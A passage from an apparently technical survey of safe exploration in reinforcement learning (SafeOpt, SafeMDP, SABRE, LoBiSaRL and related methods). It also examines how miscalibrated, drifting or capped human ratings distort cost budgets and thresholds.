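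| Spot | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 metre away | 0.749 | 0.103 | 0.54 | yes |
| B, 2 metres away | 0.671 | 0.162 | 0.35 | no |

Spot B is probably safe, since its mean is well above 0.5, but the robot is not yet allowed to go there. It drives to A instead and measures 0.78. This measurement raises the mean at B to 0.707, lowers its standard deviation to 0.093, and raises its lower limit to 0.52, so B now counts as safe too. The robot can expand its safe region step by step this way.

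The original proofs use a slightly different rule, which assumes that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance (L is the *Lipschitz constant*). A spot is safe if some certified spot's lower limit, minus L times the distance between them, is still at or above the threshold. After the first reading, the lower limit at the starting spot is 0.69. If grip changes by at most 0.15 per metre, everything within 1.2 metres is safe, which again includes A but not B.

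### From single choices to a rover on Mars

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) began this line of research with an algorithm called SafeOpt. In its setting, an agent repeatedly picks one option from a fixed list, such as the settings of a medical device, and receives a noisy score for it. The score is both the reward and the safety value. The agent has to find the option with the highest score without ever trying one whose true score is below a safety threshold.

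In each round, SafeOpt considers the certified options that could still be the best and those that could certify new options if they turned out well. It tries whichever of these has the widest gap between its upper and lower limits. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, every option it tries is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it finds an option within ε of the best one it can safely reach. An excellent option may remain out of reach if the agent could only learn about it by testing unsafe ones. The bound on the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε at least quadruples the bound.

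The proof requires extreme caution. It sets the square of the multiplier to

$$\beta_t^2=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$$

where B limits how irregular the safety function can be, and γ_t is the most information that t readings can provide about it. (The papers write β_t for this square.) Even with B and γ_t equal to 1, δ equal to 0.05 and only 100 readings, the multiplier is about 360 standard deviations. The robot on the polished floor would need more than ten thousand readings at its starting spot before it could certify a single neighbor.

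Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on simulated functions and two real datasets. One contained measurements of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, from 351 electrical stimulations in 126 electrode configurations. Bad configurations are often painful and set back recovery, so the muscle response had to stay above a threshold. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safe configurations, while a standard algorithm without the constraint soon chose unsafe ones.

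The other data set contained ratings of 1,682 movies by 943 people, from 1 to 5. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the movie below the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* a 5, the unconstrained algorithm's fourth recommendation was below this threshold, while SafeOpt's first four were all above it. Over 300 recommendations, SafeOpt very rarely picked an unsafe movie.

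This test uses human ratings as the safety value, but under easy conditions. The algorithm has to predict a user's movie rating itself, so the rating can't be wrong in the way that a rating of danger can be wrong about the danger. The ratings also came from a stored table, so no user could change their mind.

**SafeMDP** extends the idea to an agent that moves. A robot can't jump to any certified state, because it has to cross whatever lies between. A state can also be safe in itself and still be a trap, like the floor of a crater with walls too steep to climb. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore let the agent enter a state only if it passes three tests:

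$$\hat S_t=S_t\,\cap\,R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\,\cap\,\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})$$

The first set, S_t, contains the states whose safety value is high enough according to the readings. The second contains the states that the agent can reach in one step from Ŝ_{t−1}, the region it could already use. The third contains the states from which it can return to that region through states in S_t, in any number of steps. The agent then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state that might expand the region.

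With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to an error of ε. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, leaving only the safety value unknown.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation of a Mars rover, using real height data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover fails on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. It started on a plain with a hill in one corner and a crater in another, and measured heights with a noise of 7.5 centimetres. Over 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without taking an unsafe action. Without the test for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. When the rover ignored the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted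 an unsafe action. A version that visited the most uncertain safe state, without checking which states could expand the safe region, was safe but explored only a small part of it.

The proof does not cover this result, because the researchers replaced its multiplier with a constant. By their formula, the constant comes to about 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls further than that below its mean about 8% of the time. They partly compensated by setting the threshold at 25 degrees instead of 30, which left a margin of 11 centimetres of height on every one-metre step. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration, and nobody could check such tuning in advance on an unknown planet.

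SafeMDP explores without pursuing any reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward in an algorithm called SNO-MDP. The agent first expands the safe region as in SafeMDP, then maximizes reward inside it. A second Gaussian process models the reward, which is also unknown. The agent uses the lower limit for safety and the upper limit for reward, so it tries states that might prove valuable. The assumptions are those of SafeMDP plus a smooth reward. With high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and, after a finite number of steps, follows a policy close to the best safe one. The proof uses a newer formula for the multiplier, which gives a value in the low single digits where the older one gives 360.

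Exploring the whole safe region wastes time if the reward lies close to the start, so Wachi and Sui add a stopping rule called ES². It favors further exploration by assuming that every uncertain state is safe and has the highest reward within its limits, while certified states have the lowest reward within theirs. If the best policy under these assumptions still stays inside the certified region, further exploration can't lead to a better policy and the first stage ends. A more practical version, P-ES², weights each uncertain state by the probability that it is safe. It keeps the guarantee on safety but loses the one on reward.

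They tested these versions on a smaller piece of Mars, 40 by 30 squares, with an artificial reward. The scores are relative to an agent that knew all the rewards and safety values in advance:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that pursues reward while exploring | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
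| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action, so the experiment shows which of them earns more reward but not which is safer.

### A linear cost with unknown transitions

All of these methods require knowing where each action leads, which rules out most real settings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) drops this requirement and allows random transitions, but assumes a simpler form of safety. The cost must stay at or below a threshold τ at every step, and it is a weighted sum of d known features φ(s,a) of the state and action, with unknown weights. For the delivery robot, the cost of a move might be 0.3 times its speed plus 0.4 times the weight of its load. The rewards and transition probabilities must also be linear in the same features.

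The agent estimates the weights from noisy cost readings and considers only actions whose highest plausible cost is within the threshold. In simplified form, the rule is

$$\langle\hat w,\phi(s,a)\rangle+\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{A^{-1}}\le\tau$$

where ŵ holds the estimated weights. The matrix A summarizes the features of earlier actions, and the second term is large for combinations of features that the agent has rarely tried. This is the Gaussian-process rule with the direction reversed. A reading can teach the agent more here, because the same weights apply everywhere. In the Gaussian-process example, a reading says little about spots far away.

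With high probability, the algorithm never violates the threshold, and its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy, is at most of the order of

$$\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T},\qquad \kappa=\frac{2H}{\tau-\tau_0}+1$$

up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps per run and T the total number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The number τ_0 is the cost of an action known to be safe. In runs of three steps, κ is 13 if this action is 0.5 below the threshold and 61 if it is only 0.1 below. A safe action close to the limit leaves little room for trying anything else.

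The algorithm requires a safe action in every state, along with that action's exact cost. If the cost is unknown, the agent must first estimate it by repeating the action. With 10,000 planned runs and a true cost 0.2 below the threshold, this takes about 3,700 to 14,700 repetitions.

The agent must also be able to move gradually from the safe action towards any other, as when steering a car. If it has only two very different actions, it may never learn that the second is also safe. Amani and colleagues give a randomized version that doesn't need this condition, but it keeps only the average cost of the agent's random choice within the threshold, so the cost of a single action can still exceed it.

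In 10,000 simulated runs of three steps each, with five features and a threshold of 0.5, the original version never violated the constraint. A standard algorithm, used for comparison, subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight between 0.8 and 0.95. Higher weights reduced both violations and reward. The readings were very accurate, with a noise level of 0.01, one fiftieth of the threshold.

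Two papers from 2026 follow the same pattern. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* uses the setup of Wachi and Sui, in which transitions are known but reward and safety values are not, and relies on a limit on how fast these values change between states. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies the idea to controller settings instead of individual states. Each experiment runs the controller with one setting and gives noisy readings, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run. The method needs upper and lower bounds that hold for all settings at once, with a probability the user chooses.

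*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Gaussian processes to model the unknown transitions instead of the safety value. It draws many possible versions of the transitions and requires the policy to satisfy the constraints under all of them. The formal guarantee can require a large number of draws, but far fewer were enough for safe policies in practice. As with SafeMDP, the version that works well in experiments is less cautious than the one in the proof.

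### What a number adds to a safe or unsafe label

A small calculation shows how much more useful noisy numbers can be than correct labels in a case like the one Bennett and colleagues describe. Suppose each state s is a point on a line from 0 to 10 and its safety value is 5 − s, so states below 5 are safe. The learner knows that the value is a linear function of s, but not its slope or intercept. It has feedback on ten states, five spread evenly between 0 and 2 and five spread evenly between 8 and 10.

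With correct labels, the edge could be anywhere between 2 and 8. The learner can instead fit a line through numeric readings whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the readings fall close to the true line, the 95% interval for the edge runs from about 4.7 to 5.3, which is about a tenth as wide as the range the labels leave.

A learner that has to stay safe can't take the five readings between 8 and 10. It can still certify states up to about 3.4 from the five readings on the safe side, because they show how fast the value is falling. With five "safe" labels instead, it can't certify anything beyond the last labelled state, at 2. An agent that stays safe gets the same label for all its own actions, so it can't tell from those labels that it is getting close to the edge.

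Numbers have this advantage only if the assumed shape is right. If the safety value drops suddenly at 3, an algorithm that relies on the fitted line will certify unsafe states as safe.

Labels can match numeric measurements if the learner chooses which states to ask about. Labeling the state in the middle of the gap always halves it, so four such labels shrink the gap from 6 to less than 0.4. But the agent must not visit unsafe states to get these labels, so someone has to judge actions it has not taken. A person can often do this from a picture of the situation, but a wheel sensor can't measure a floor the robot has not touched.

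### Guarantees from binary labels

SABRE, the algorithm of Bennett and colleagues, uses such an evaluator. Between runs, it can have the evaluator label any action as safe or unsafe in any state the agent has already seen. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules for telling safe from unsafe actions and discards every rule that contradicts a label. The *region of disagreement* consists of the states where the remaining rules disagree about some action. Outside this region, the safety of every action is known, provided that the true rule is among the candidates and the labels are correct.

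The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It collects the policies that are safe under every remaining rule.
2. Among these, it trains a policy to reach the region of disagreement, with an artificial reward for getting there.
3. It runs this policy and asks for labels only for the state-action pairs on which the rules disagree.
4. It discards the rules that the new labels contradict.

At the end, the algorithm trains on the real reward, using only policies that are certain to be safe. Pursuing the real reward from the start and asking for a label whenever safety is unclear would also produce labels, but with no control over how fast the uncertainty shrinks or how many labels this takes.

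Under these assumptions, the agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, whereas the numeric methods guarantee this only with high probability. The final policy is within ε of the best safe one with a probability that the designer chooses. Apart from minor factors, the number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε). If the designer reduces ε from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/ε grows a hundredfold and log(1/ε) only threefold. The number of labels grows slowly because, much as with the line of states, each round of labels roughly halves the remaining uncertainty.

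SABRE needs one policy that is always safe, such as standing still or handing control to an expert. It also needs a training method that reliably finds good policies, and limits on the complexity of both the environment and the candidate rules. It assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. A single wrong label also breaks the guarantee, because it permanently removes the true rule from the candidates.

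The test used a small artificial environment with four actions and runs of five steps. The agent could take a high-reward path on which it learned about safety slowly, or a low-reward path on which it learned quickly. Over 7,000 runs, SABRE first took the low-reward path, then reached nearly the best possible reward, and never took an unsafe action. PPO, trained without regard to safety, reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. SABRE used labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 labels if the count covers only the 35,000 actions taken, or 280 if it covers all four actions in each state. A person could supply either number in an afternoon. However, the environment was designed to favor learning about safety first, and the labels came from a program that never made a mistake.

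**LoBiSaRL** does not require a policy that is safe from every state. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) argues that such a policy often does not exist. For example, no driver can avoid a crash at 100 kilometres per hour one metre from a wall. An agent must therefore avoid getting into such situations, so it is not enough to check only whether the next action is safe.

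The algorithm also allows for noise in the labels. It assumes a hidden safety score that is linear in known features, and a fixed curve that turns the score into the probability of a "safe" label. With the usual logistic curve, a score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 6.9 means 99.9%. The algorithm estimates the score from the labels and permits an action only if

$$\ell(s_t,a_t)-F_t\ge z$$

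Here ℓ is the lower limit of the current score, F_t is the most the score could fall before the end of the run, and z is the required minimum. The minimum has to be high because the risk adds up over the steps. To have a 95% probability of staying safe for 50 steps, the agent needs about a 99.9% probability of staying safe at each step.

To calculate F_t, the algorithm needs a known cautious policy that changes the state only slightly at each step, such as driving at a low constant speed. Some of the possible fall is unavoidable even under this policy, and the rest depends on how far the agent departs from it. A Lagrange multiplier controls these departures, so the agent can depart further when its safety margin is large. The features must also change gradually from state to state. These conditions replace the policy that SABRE needs, but a designer must still quantify how fast the state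 and the features can change.

Wachi and colleagues compared five agents on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 squares, in runs of 50 steps. An agent moved in its chosen direction only 80% of the time.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Checks only the next action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |
| Fits a linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Acts at random | 0.32 | 23.2 |

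LoBiSaRL was the only agent that took no unsafe actions, but it gave up some reward. The agent with the linear model, which follows the approach of Amani and colleagues but receives labels instead of numbers, was hardly safer than the random one. A method designed for numeric readings can't simply treat "safe" and "unsafe" as 1 and 0. The test favored LoBiSaRL in one respect, because the grids followed exactly the kind of safety model it assumes.

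### What the proofs require of the readings

The guarantees rest on different kinds of prior knowledge:

| Method | Feedback | Where actions lead | Safe starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | noisy numbers | does not apply | one safe option |
| SafeMDP, SNO-MDP | noisy numbers | known, without chance | a set of safe states |
| Linear method | noisy numbers | unknown, with chance | a safe action in every state |
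| SABRE | correct labels | unknown, with chance | a policy that is always safe |
| LoBiSaRL | noisy labels | unknown, with chance | a cautious policy |

All the numeric methods also require a known threshold in the same units as the readings. For grip, an engineer can find it with braking tests. For danger ratings from 1 to 5, someone has to decide which rating separates safe from unsafe, and a mistake there moves the edge of the whole certified region. In the movie test, the researchers used the average rating, which is convenient but doesn't by itself separate safe from unsafe.

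The readings must also stay on one fixed scale, because the proofs assume a single safety function that does not change. SafeOpt and SafeMDP depend heavily on this assumption. They keep the tightest limits computed so far, so a state once classified as safe stays classified as safe. If a sensor reads too high for its first week and an engineer then recalibrates it, the states certified as safe that week remain certified.

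The guarantees also require that the errors average out to zero, whatever happened before, and that very large errors be impossible or extremely rare. The Gaussian-process formulas also assume that the errors are independent of each other. Under these conditions, 100 readings of one spot reduce the typical error from 0.05 to 0.005, and the safe region can grow as the uncertainty shrinks. If every reading is 0.1 too high, the calculated uncertainty shrinks just as fast, but the estimate stays 0.1 too high. If several readings share the same mistake, each one still reduces the calculated uncertainty as if it were independent evidence.

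Whether human ratings come close enough to meeting these demands is a matter for experiments with raters.

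## What errors in the numbers do to the constraint

How accurate a rating has to be depends on how training uses it. The same ratings can be accurate enough to show which of two policies is safer but not whether either one is within a budget. The derivations and examples below without a cited source follow from the definitions and do not come from published work.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

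Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. Three of his four types matter for safety scores:

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose no information | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | any change that keeps the order | a threshold at each step |
| Interval | temperature in Celsius | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | a reward, in runs of fixed length |
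| Ratio | length in metres | multiplying by a positive number | a budget |

The last column, which is not from Stevens, applies his types to reinforcement learning on the assumption that the person who sets the limit uses the same scale as the raters.

The steps on an ordinal scale can be of any size. If a rater grades three clips 1, 2 and 3 for danger, changing the 3 to 30 keeps the order, and a threshold of 2 still allows the same two clips. The size of the steps does matter for a reward, because policies involve chance. Earning 2 on every run is as good as earning 1 or 3 with equal probability, but much worse than earning 1 or 30 with equal probability.

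An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so its ratios have no meaning. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so sums and multiples have a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science* adds a stricter type for counts, where the unit is also fixed. The cost in Safety Gym is a count of unsafe steps, so it can be added up and compared with a budget as it is.

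A cost budget requires adding scores together, but ratings from people usually can't be assumed to have equal steps or a zero that means no danger. Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal, that attempts to build interval scales sometimes succeeded, and that psychologists seldom needed a true zero. He knew of a few ratio scales, such as one for loudness based on listeners' judgments of how many times louder one tone was than another. The physicist Norman Campbell objected that putting sensations in order does not justify adding them, since nobody can lay two sensations end to end like rulers.

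### Why a budget asks more than a reward

Suppose every run lasts exactly T steps, and the recorded reward is a·r + b instead of the true reward r, with a positive. The total for a run is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a\,r_t+b)=a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t+bT$$

Every policy gets the same extra bT, and multiplying all totals by a positive number preserves their order, so the best policy stays the best. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) proves the same for discounted rewards in infinite runs. The fixed length matters because, if runs can end early, a bonus of b per step rewards the agent for prolonging them.

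If the recorded cost is a·c + b instead, training compares the distorted total with an undistorted budget:

$$a\,J_C(\pi)+bT\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J_C(\pi)\le\frac{d-bT}{a}$$

The agent behaves as if its budget were (d − bT)/a. With a budget of 25 and runs of 1,000 steps, small errors have large effects:

| Error in the cost | a | b | Effective budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 25 |
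| Every step 0.01 too high | 1 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Every step 0.01 too low | 1 | −0.01 | 35 |
| Every cost doubled | 2 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Every cost halved | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |

An error of 0.01 per step matters this much because a budget of 25 allows an average cost of only 0.025 per step. Discounting does not help, because with a discount factor of 0.99 and a long run, the budget shrinks to 2.5 and the accumulated error to 1, which is still 40% of the budget.

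With accurate costs, the agent from the earlier example, which mixes policy A (reward 10, cost 40) with policy B (reward 6, cost 10), uses A on half of its runs. If the cost of every step is recorded 0.01 too low, the agent uses A on five runs in six, and its measured cost still meets the budget. If the cost of every step is recorded 0.01 too high, it uses A on only one run in six, and its average reward drops from 8 to 6.7. If the recorded costs are more than 0.015 too high per step, even B appears to exceed the budget, so no mixture satisfies the constraint and the Lagrange multiplier rises without limit.

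A threshold is much less sensitive, because errors don't accumulate over a run. The same distortion changes a threshold ξ to (ξ − b)/a, so an error of 0.01 moves it by only 0.01.

### Random errors

Errors that are independent and average zero have little effect on a measured total. If the error at each step has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total for a run of 1,000 steps is typically off by about 16, but the average over a batch of 30 runs is off by only about 3. The direction of the error also changes from batch to batch, so the multiplier is sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low.

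At the bottom of a scale, however, random mistakes raise the average cost, because a safe step already has the lowest possible cost. Suppose a rater labels each step 0 or 1 and wrongly marks one safe step in a hundred as unsafe. A run of 1,000 mostly safe steps then gains about 10 units of false cost, and the effective budget falls from 25 to about 15. If the rater also misses a tenth of the unsafe steps, the effective budget recovers only to about 17, because there are far fewer unsafe steps to mislabel.

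Training can also turn random errors into a bias. Suppose two actions both lead to a future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. An agent that tries to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify this effect as a main cause of violations during training. They compared the cost predictions of CPO and PID Lagrangian agents with true values averaged over 1,000 runs and found the predictions consistently too low. Their method stores unsafe states and adds a cost to states that resemble them. It considerably reduced violations while earning a similar reward.

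These agents received exact costs from a simulator, and the noise came only from their neural networks. Noisy ratings would add to it.

### Personal zero points and units

A rater whose zero point is off shifts every score by roughly the same amount. Suppose one rater scores every step 0.02 too high, another scores accurately, and each handles half of the runs. The average cost per step is then 0.01 too high, and the effective budget is again 15. As with a biased sensor, collecting more ratings from the same two people doesn't reduce the error. Hiring more raters helps only if their zero points scatter around the true one. *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) illustrates this with faulty thermometers.

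A rater who uses a personal unit stretches or shrinks the cost scale. If the rater gives every event half its true cost, the effective budget doubles. Even a reward is distorted when different raters judge different policies, because a and b then vary between policies, and a reckless policy can outscore a careful one if its rater is more lenient.

Statisticians can estimate some of these differences if several raters score the same items. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) gives each rater a severity on each questionnaire item, a bias towards each person they rate, personal boundaries between the scale points, and a measure of how sharply they tell good from bad. But a person's true level affects the probability of each score only through its difference from a difficulty that includes the rater's severity. If the true level and the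 difficulty were both one unit higher for everyone, the ratings would look the same. Such a model can therefore show that one rater is harsher than another, but not whether the whole group is too harsh, which matters just as much for a budget.

### Events beyond the top of the scale

Suppose the delivery robot can take two routes, and raters score each incident from 0 to 5. On the first route, it scrapes a wall once per round, which really is a 5. On the second, it seriously injures someone once in 100 rounds, which is a thousand times worse. The raters have to give this a 5 as well:

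| Route | True average cost | Average cost on the 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| One scrape per round | 5 | 5 |
| One serious injury in 100 rounds | 50 | 0.05 |

With a budget of 5, the second route satisfies the constraint in training, although it is really ten times over the limit. Training also favors the second route if both earn the same reward.

A higher multiplier on cost cannot correct this. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an extreme example with two actions and a budget of zero. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, while the safe action has a reward and cost of 0. The cost model's training data does not include the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent chooses the unsafe action, and the real violations keep raising the multiplier, but the choice never changes because the multiplier is applied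 to a predicted cost of zero. With the robot's capped scale, the multiplier also responds to the capped numbers, so it no longer signals that something is wrong.

A designer can avoid the problem by counting serious injuries as a separate cost with its own, much smaller budget. Raters then only have to recognize a serious injury, without deciding how many scrapes it equals.

### Drift, and budgets set by someone else

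Raters' standards also shift as they work. A person who has watched close passes all afternoon may score them more mildly than in the morning. If the scores start out accurate and drift steadily to 0.02 below the true cost by the end of a session, the average error is −0.01 and the effective budget is 35.

Drift is especially misleading when people score new behavior during training. Suppose a policy's true cost is 50 per run, and over several weeks the raters gradually come to score everything at half its former value. The measured cost falls from 50 to 25, so the policy appears to have learned to meet its budget even though it has not changed. Scoring old and new clips in random order would expose the drift, because the old clips would also score lower than they did before.

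Mignemi and colleagues separate two ways that the order of ratings can affect scores. A score can depend on the person the rater judged just before, and the rater's ability to tell good from bad can change gradually through practice or fatigue. When people rate clips of the robot, the first effect could make a near miss look harmless after a collision.

The last error in this list can occur even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a building manager sets a cost budget of 25 per round, intending one unit for each time somebody has to jump aside. The raters instead give one unit whenever the robot comes within half a metre of a person, which happens five times as often. The robot is then allowed only about five jumps per round instead of 25. If the raters gave a unit only for something more serious than a jump, the robot would be allowed too many. The manager could adjust the budget to match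 the raters' unit, but would have to know what that unit is.

### Miscalibrated ratings can still rank

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that keeping only the order in which each rater ranks the items, and discarding the numbers, wastes information even if every rater has a personal scale of unknown shape.

In the simplest case Wang and Shah consider, two reviewers each score a different item, assigned at random, and the task is to name the better item. Each reviewer turns true values into scores by an unknown rule, which only has to give better items higher scores. Neither reviewer sees both items, so a method based on rankings can only guess. Choosing the item with the higher score is not reliably better, because one reviewer's scores may all be higher than the other's. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic method beats guessing in every case.

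A rule that involves chance does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2},\qquad\text{for example with } w(x)=\frac{x}{1+x}$$

where y₁ and y₂ are the two scores. The larger the gap, the more the rule trusts it. Suppose the true values are 0.8 and 0.4, one reviewer reports them accurately, and the other adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.4, and the rule is right 79% of the time. If that reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 1.4 and 0.8. The higher score is now on the wrong item, but the gap is smaller, and the rule is still right 31% of the time. Overall it is right 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The proof works because the gap is always larger when the higher score belongs to the better item, whenever one reviewer scores above the other regardless of the item.

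Wang and Shah extend the result to many reviewers and to longer rankings, though the proof for rankings assumes that every true order is equally likely. The rule improves modestly on guessing. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, it made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers were accurate, it made about 25% fewer, but choosing the higher score would have made none.

None of this recovers the absolute level that a budget needs. Wang and Shah try to recover only the order of the items, and their assumptions rule out recovering more. If every true value were 10 higher and every reviewer subtracted 10 before scoring, the scores would be identical. Correcting for reviewers' personal scales requires stronger assumptions about the shape of those scales. Even then, standardizing real ratings can backfire, as the organizers of one machine-learning conference found with their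 reviewers.

### Combining comparisons with ratings

Comparisons cancel out raters' personal zero points, because a rater who adds 2 to every score adds it to both clips. They also remove all information about the absolute level of the scores. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in a model called SCoRa. Each item has a hidden score, and a comparison depends on the difference between two items' scores. The model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral item, whose score it also estimates.

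Combining ratings with comparisons can improve accuracy a great deal. Fageot and colleagues simulated 100 items in five groups, where each comparison used eight times as much of the feedback budget as a rating, and the accuracy measure gave most weight to the highest scores. Their program used ratings for a first estimate, then mostly compared the items that looked best. With the largest budget, accuracy rose from about 0.6 with one kind of feedback to over 0.9 with both, where 1 is perfect. Giving either kind as little as 10% of the budget was enough. All the feedback was simulated. The accuracy measure also ignores the unit, so doubling every estimated score would not change the result.

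The feedback again doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding 5 to every item's score and to the neutral point leaves all the differences the same and fits the feedback equally well. The level comes from the model's prior, its starting assumption about which scores are likely. Fageot and colleagues prove that when the prior allows the same spread for items and for the neutral point, the estimated scores and the neutral point add up to zero. The total would be zero whether the items were 100 clips of a careful robot or 100 clips of a reckless one.

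SCoRa can still estimate how far each clip lies above or below the neutral point. A designer could use that point as a threshold if raters took "neutral" to mean "just acceptable". Counting only the part of each score above neutral would also give a budget a zero point. But the model assumes that everyone shares one neutral point, and its unit depends on an assumption about how random people's answers are. The ratings provide an absolute level only to the extent that these assumptions hold.

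An experiment with real raters has the same limit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs, with five experts for each category of painting. The experts agreed more on the rankings from comparisons (0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on those from ratings (0.697). The researchers then placed the comparison ranking on the 1–5 scale, using the paintings with the most consistent ratings as anchors. Two ways of computing the final scores gave nearly the same result with these anchors and clearly different results without them. The researchers describe the outcome as a scale the experts agree on, not a universal one. For a budget, agreed anchors would remove differences between raters but not an error they all share.

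Comparisons can reveal the level of a cost in one special case, when people compare clips of different lengths or compare a clip with nothing happening at all. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, such comparisons determine the number for every possible step exactly. The paper studies rewards, but the same mathematics applies to costs. Comparing complete runs from the same starting point leaves a constant per step undetermined, because the constant adds the same amount to both runs.

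The proof assumes that people make mistakes in a precise pattern, with a known link between the size of a difference and the chance of choosing wrongly, so the size can be inferred from that chance. Without mistakes, comparisons of clips would fix the zero but not the unit. Skalse and colleagues warn that real people are unlikely to fit this pattern perfectly. Biases cause a further problem, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows for AI models that act as judges. If a judge favors long answers and each answer has its own unknown quality, no number of ordinary comparisons can separate the bias from real quality.

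### Are personal scales comparable?

If data cannot supply the level, raters have to share a scale from the start. Wellbeing researchers average answers to questions such as "How happy are you, from 0 to 10?" across whole countries, so they have debated for decades whether people share a scale. Plant divides the assumption behind this averaging into *linearity*, which means that each step on the scale is the same size, and *comparability*, which means that one person's 7 is the same as another's. The economists Bond and Lang argue that researchers should not assume either, and that several well-known findings about happiness do not hold under other assumptions.

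Plant replies that the question is how far people deviate from a common scale, not whether they match it perfectly. People who want others to understand them have a reason to use a vague scale in the most obvious way, with equal steps and the ends at the realistic limits of what anyone feels. After a review of the evidence, which he calls speculative and uncertain, Plant concludes that any deviations are probably too small to change more than a few findings. In the worst case, the happiness rankings of countries would shift slightly, and women would turn out to be happier than men instead of the reverse.

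Direct tests are hard to interpret. In a 2014 study by Angelini and colleagues, Germans read about a 63-year-old widower with heart problems and a close family, and judged how satisfied he was with his life. About 30% called him satisfied or very satisfied, and another 30% called him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They may have used the words differently, or they may have disagreed about the widower. The same two explanations are possible when people rate a robot's behavior differently.

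Even if Plant is right about happiness, the conclusion does not carry over to a cost budget. A shift of a tenth of a point on a 0–10 scale would hardly change a ranking of countries. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, the same shift is an error of 0.01 per step, which over 1,000 steps is enough to reduce a budget of 25 to 15. Danger also covers a much wider range than everyday moods. If raters put the worst realistic accident at 10 and spaced the points equally, an event a thousandth as bad would score 0.01, or 0 on a whole-number scale.

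### Taking the budget from a reference policy

A designer can avoid some of these problems by letting the raters' own numbers set the limit. Suppose the building manager has watched an older robot for months and considers it just safe enough. The raters score its rounds, and their average total becomes the budget for the new robot. If they distort both robots' costs in the same way and all rounds have the same length, the distortion cancels out:

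$$a\,J_C(\pi)+bT\le a\,J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})+bT\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

An interval scale is enough to set the new robot's limit at the older robot's score, and nobody has to know what one unit means. If the older robot scores 32 and the raters add 0.01 to each of 1,000 steps, the score is 10 too high, so the older robot's true cost and the new robot's true limit are both 22.

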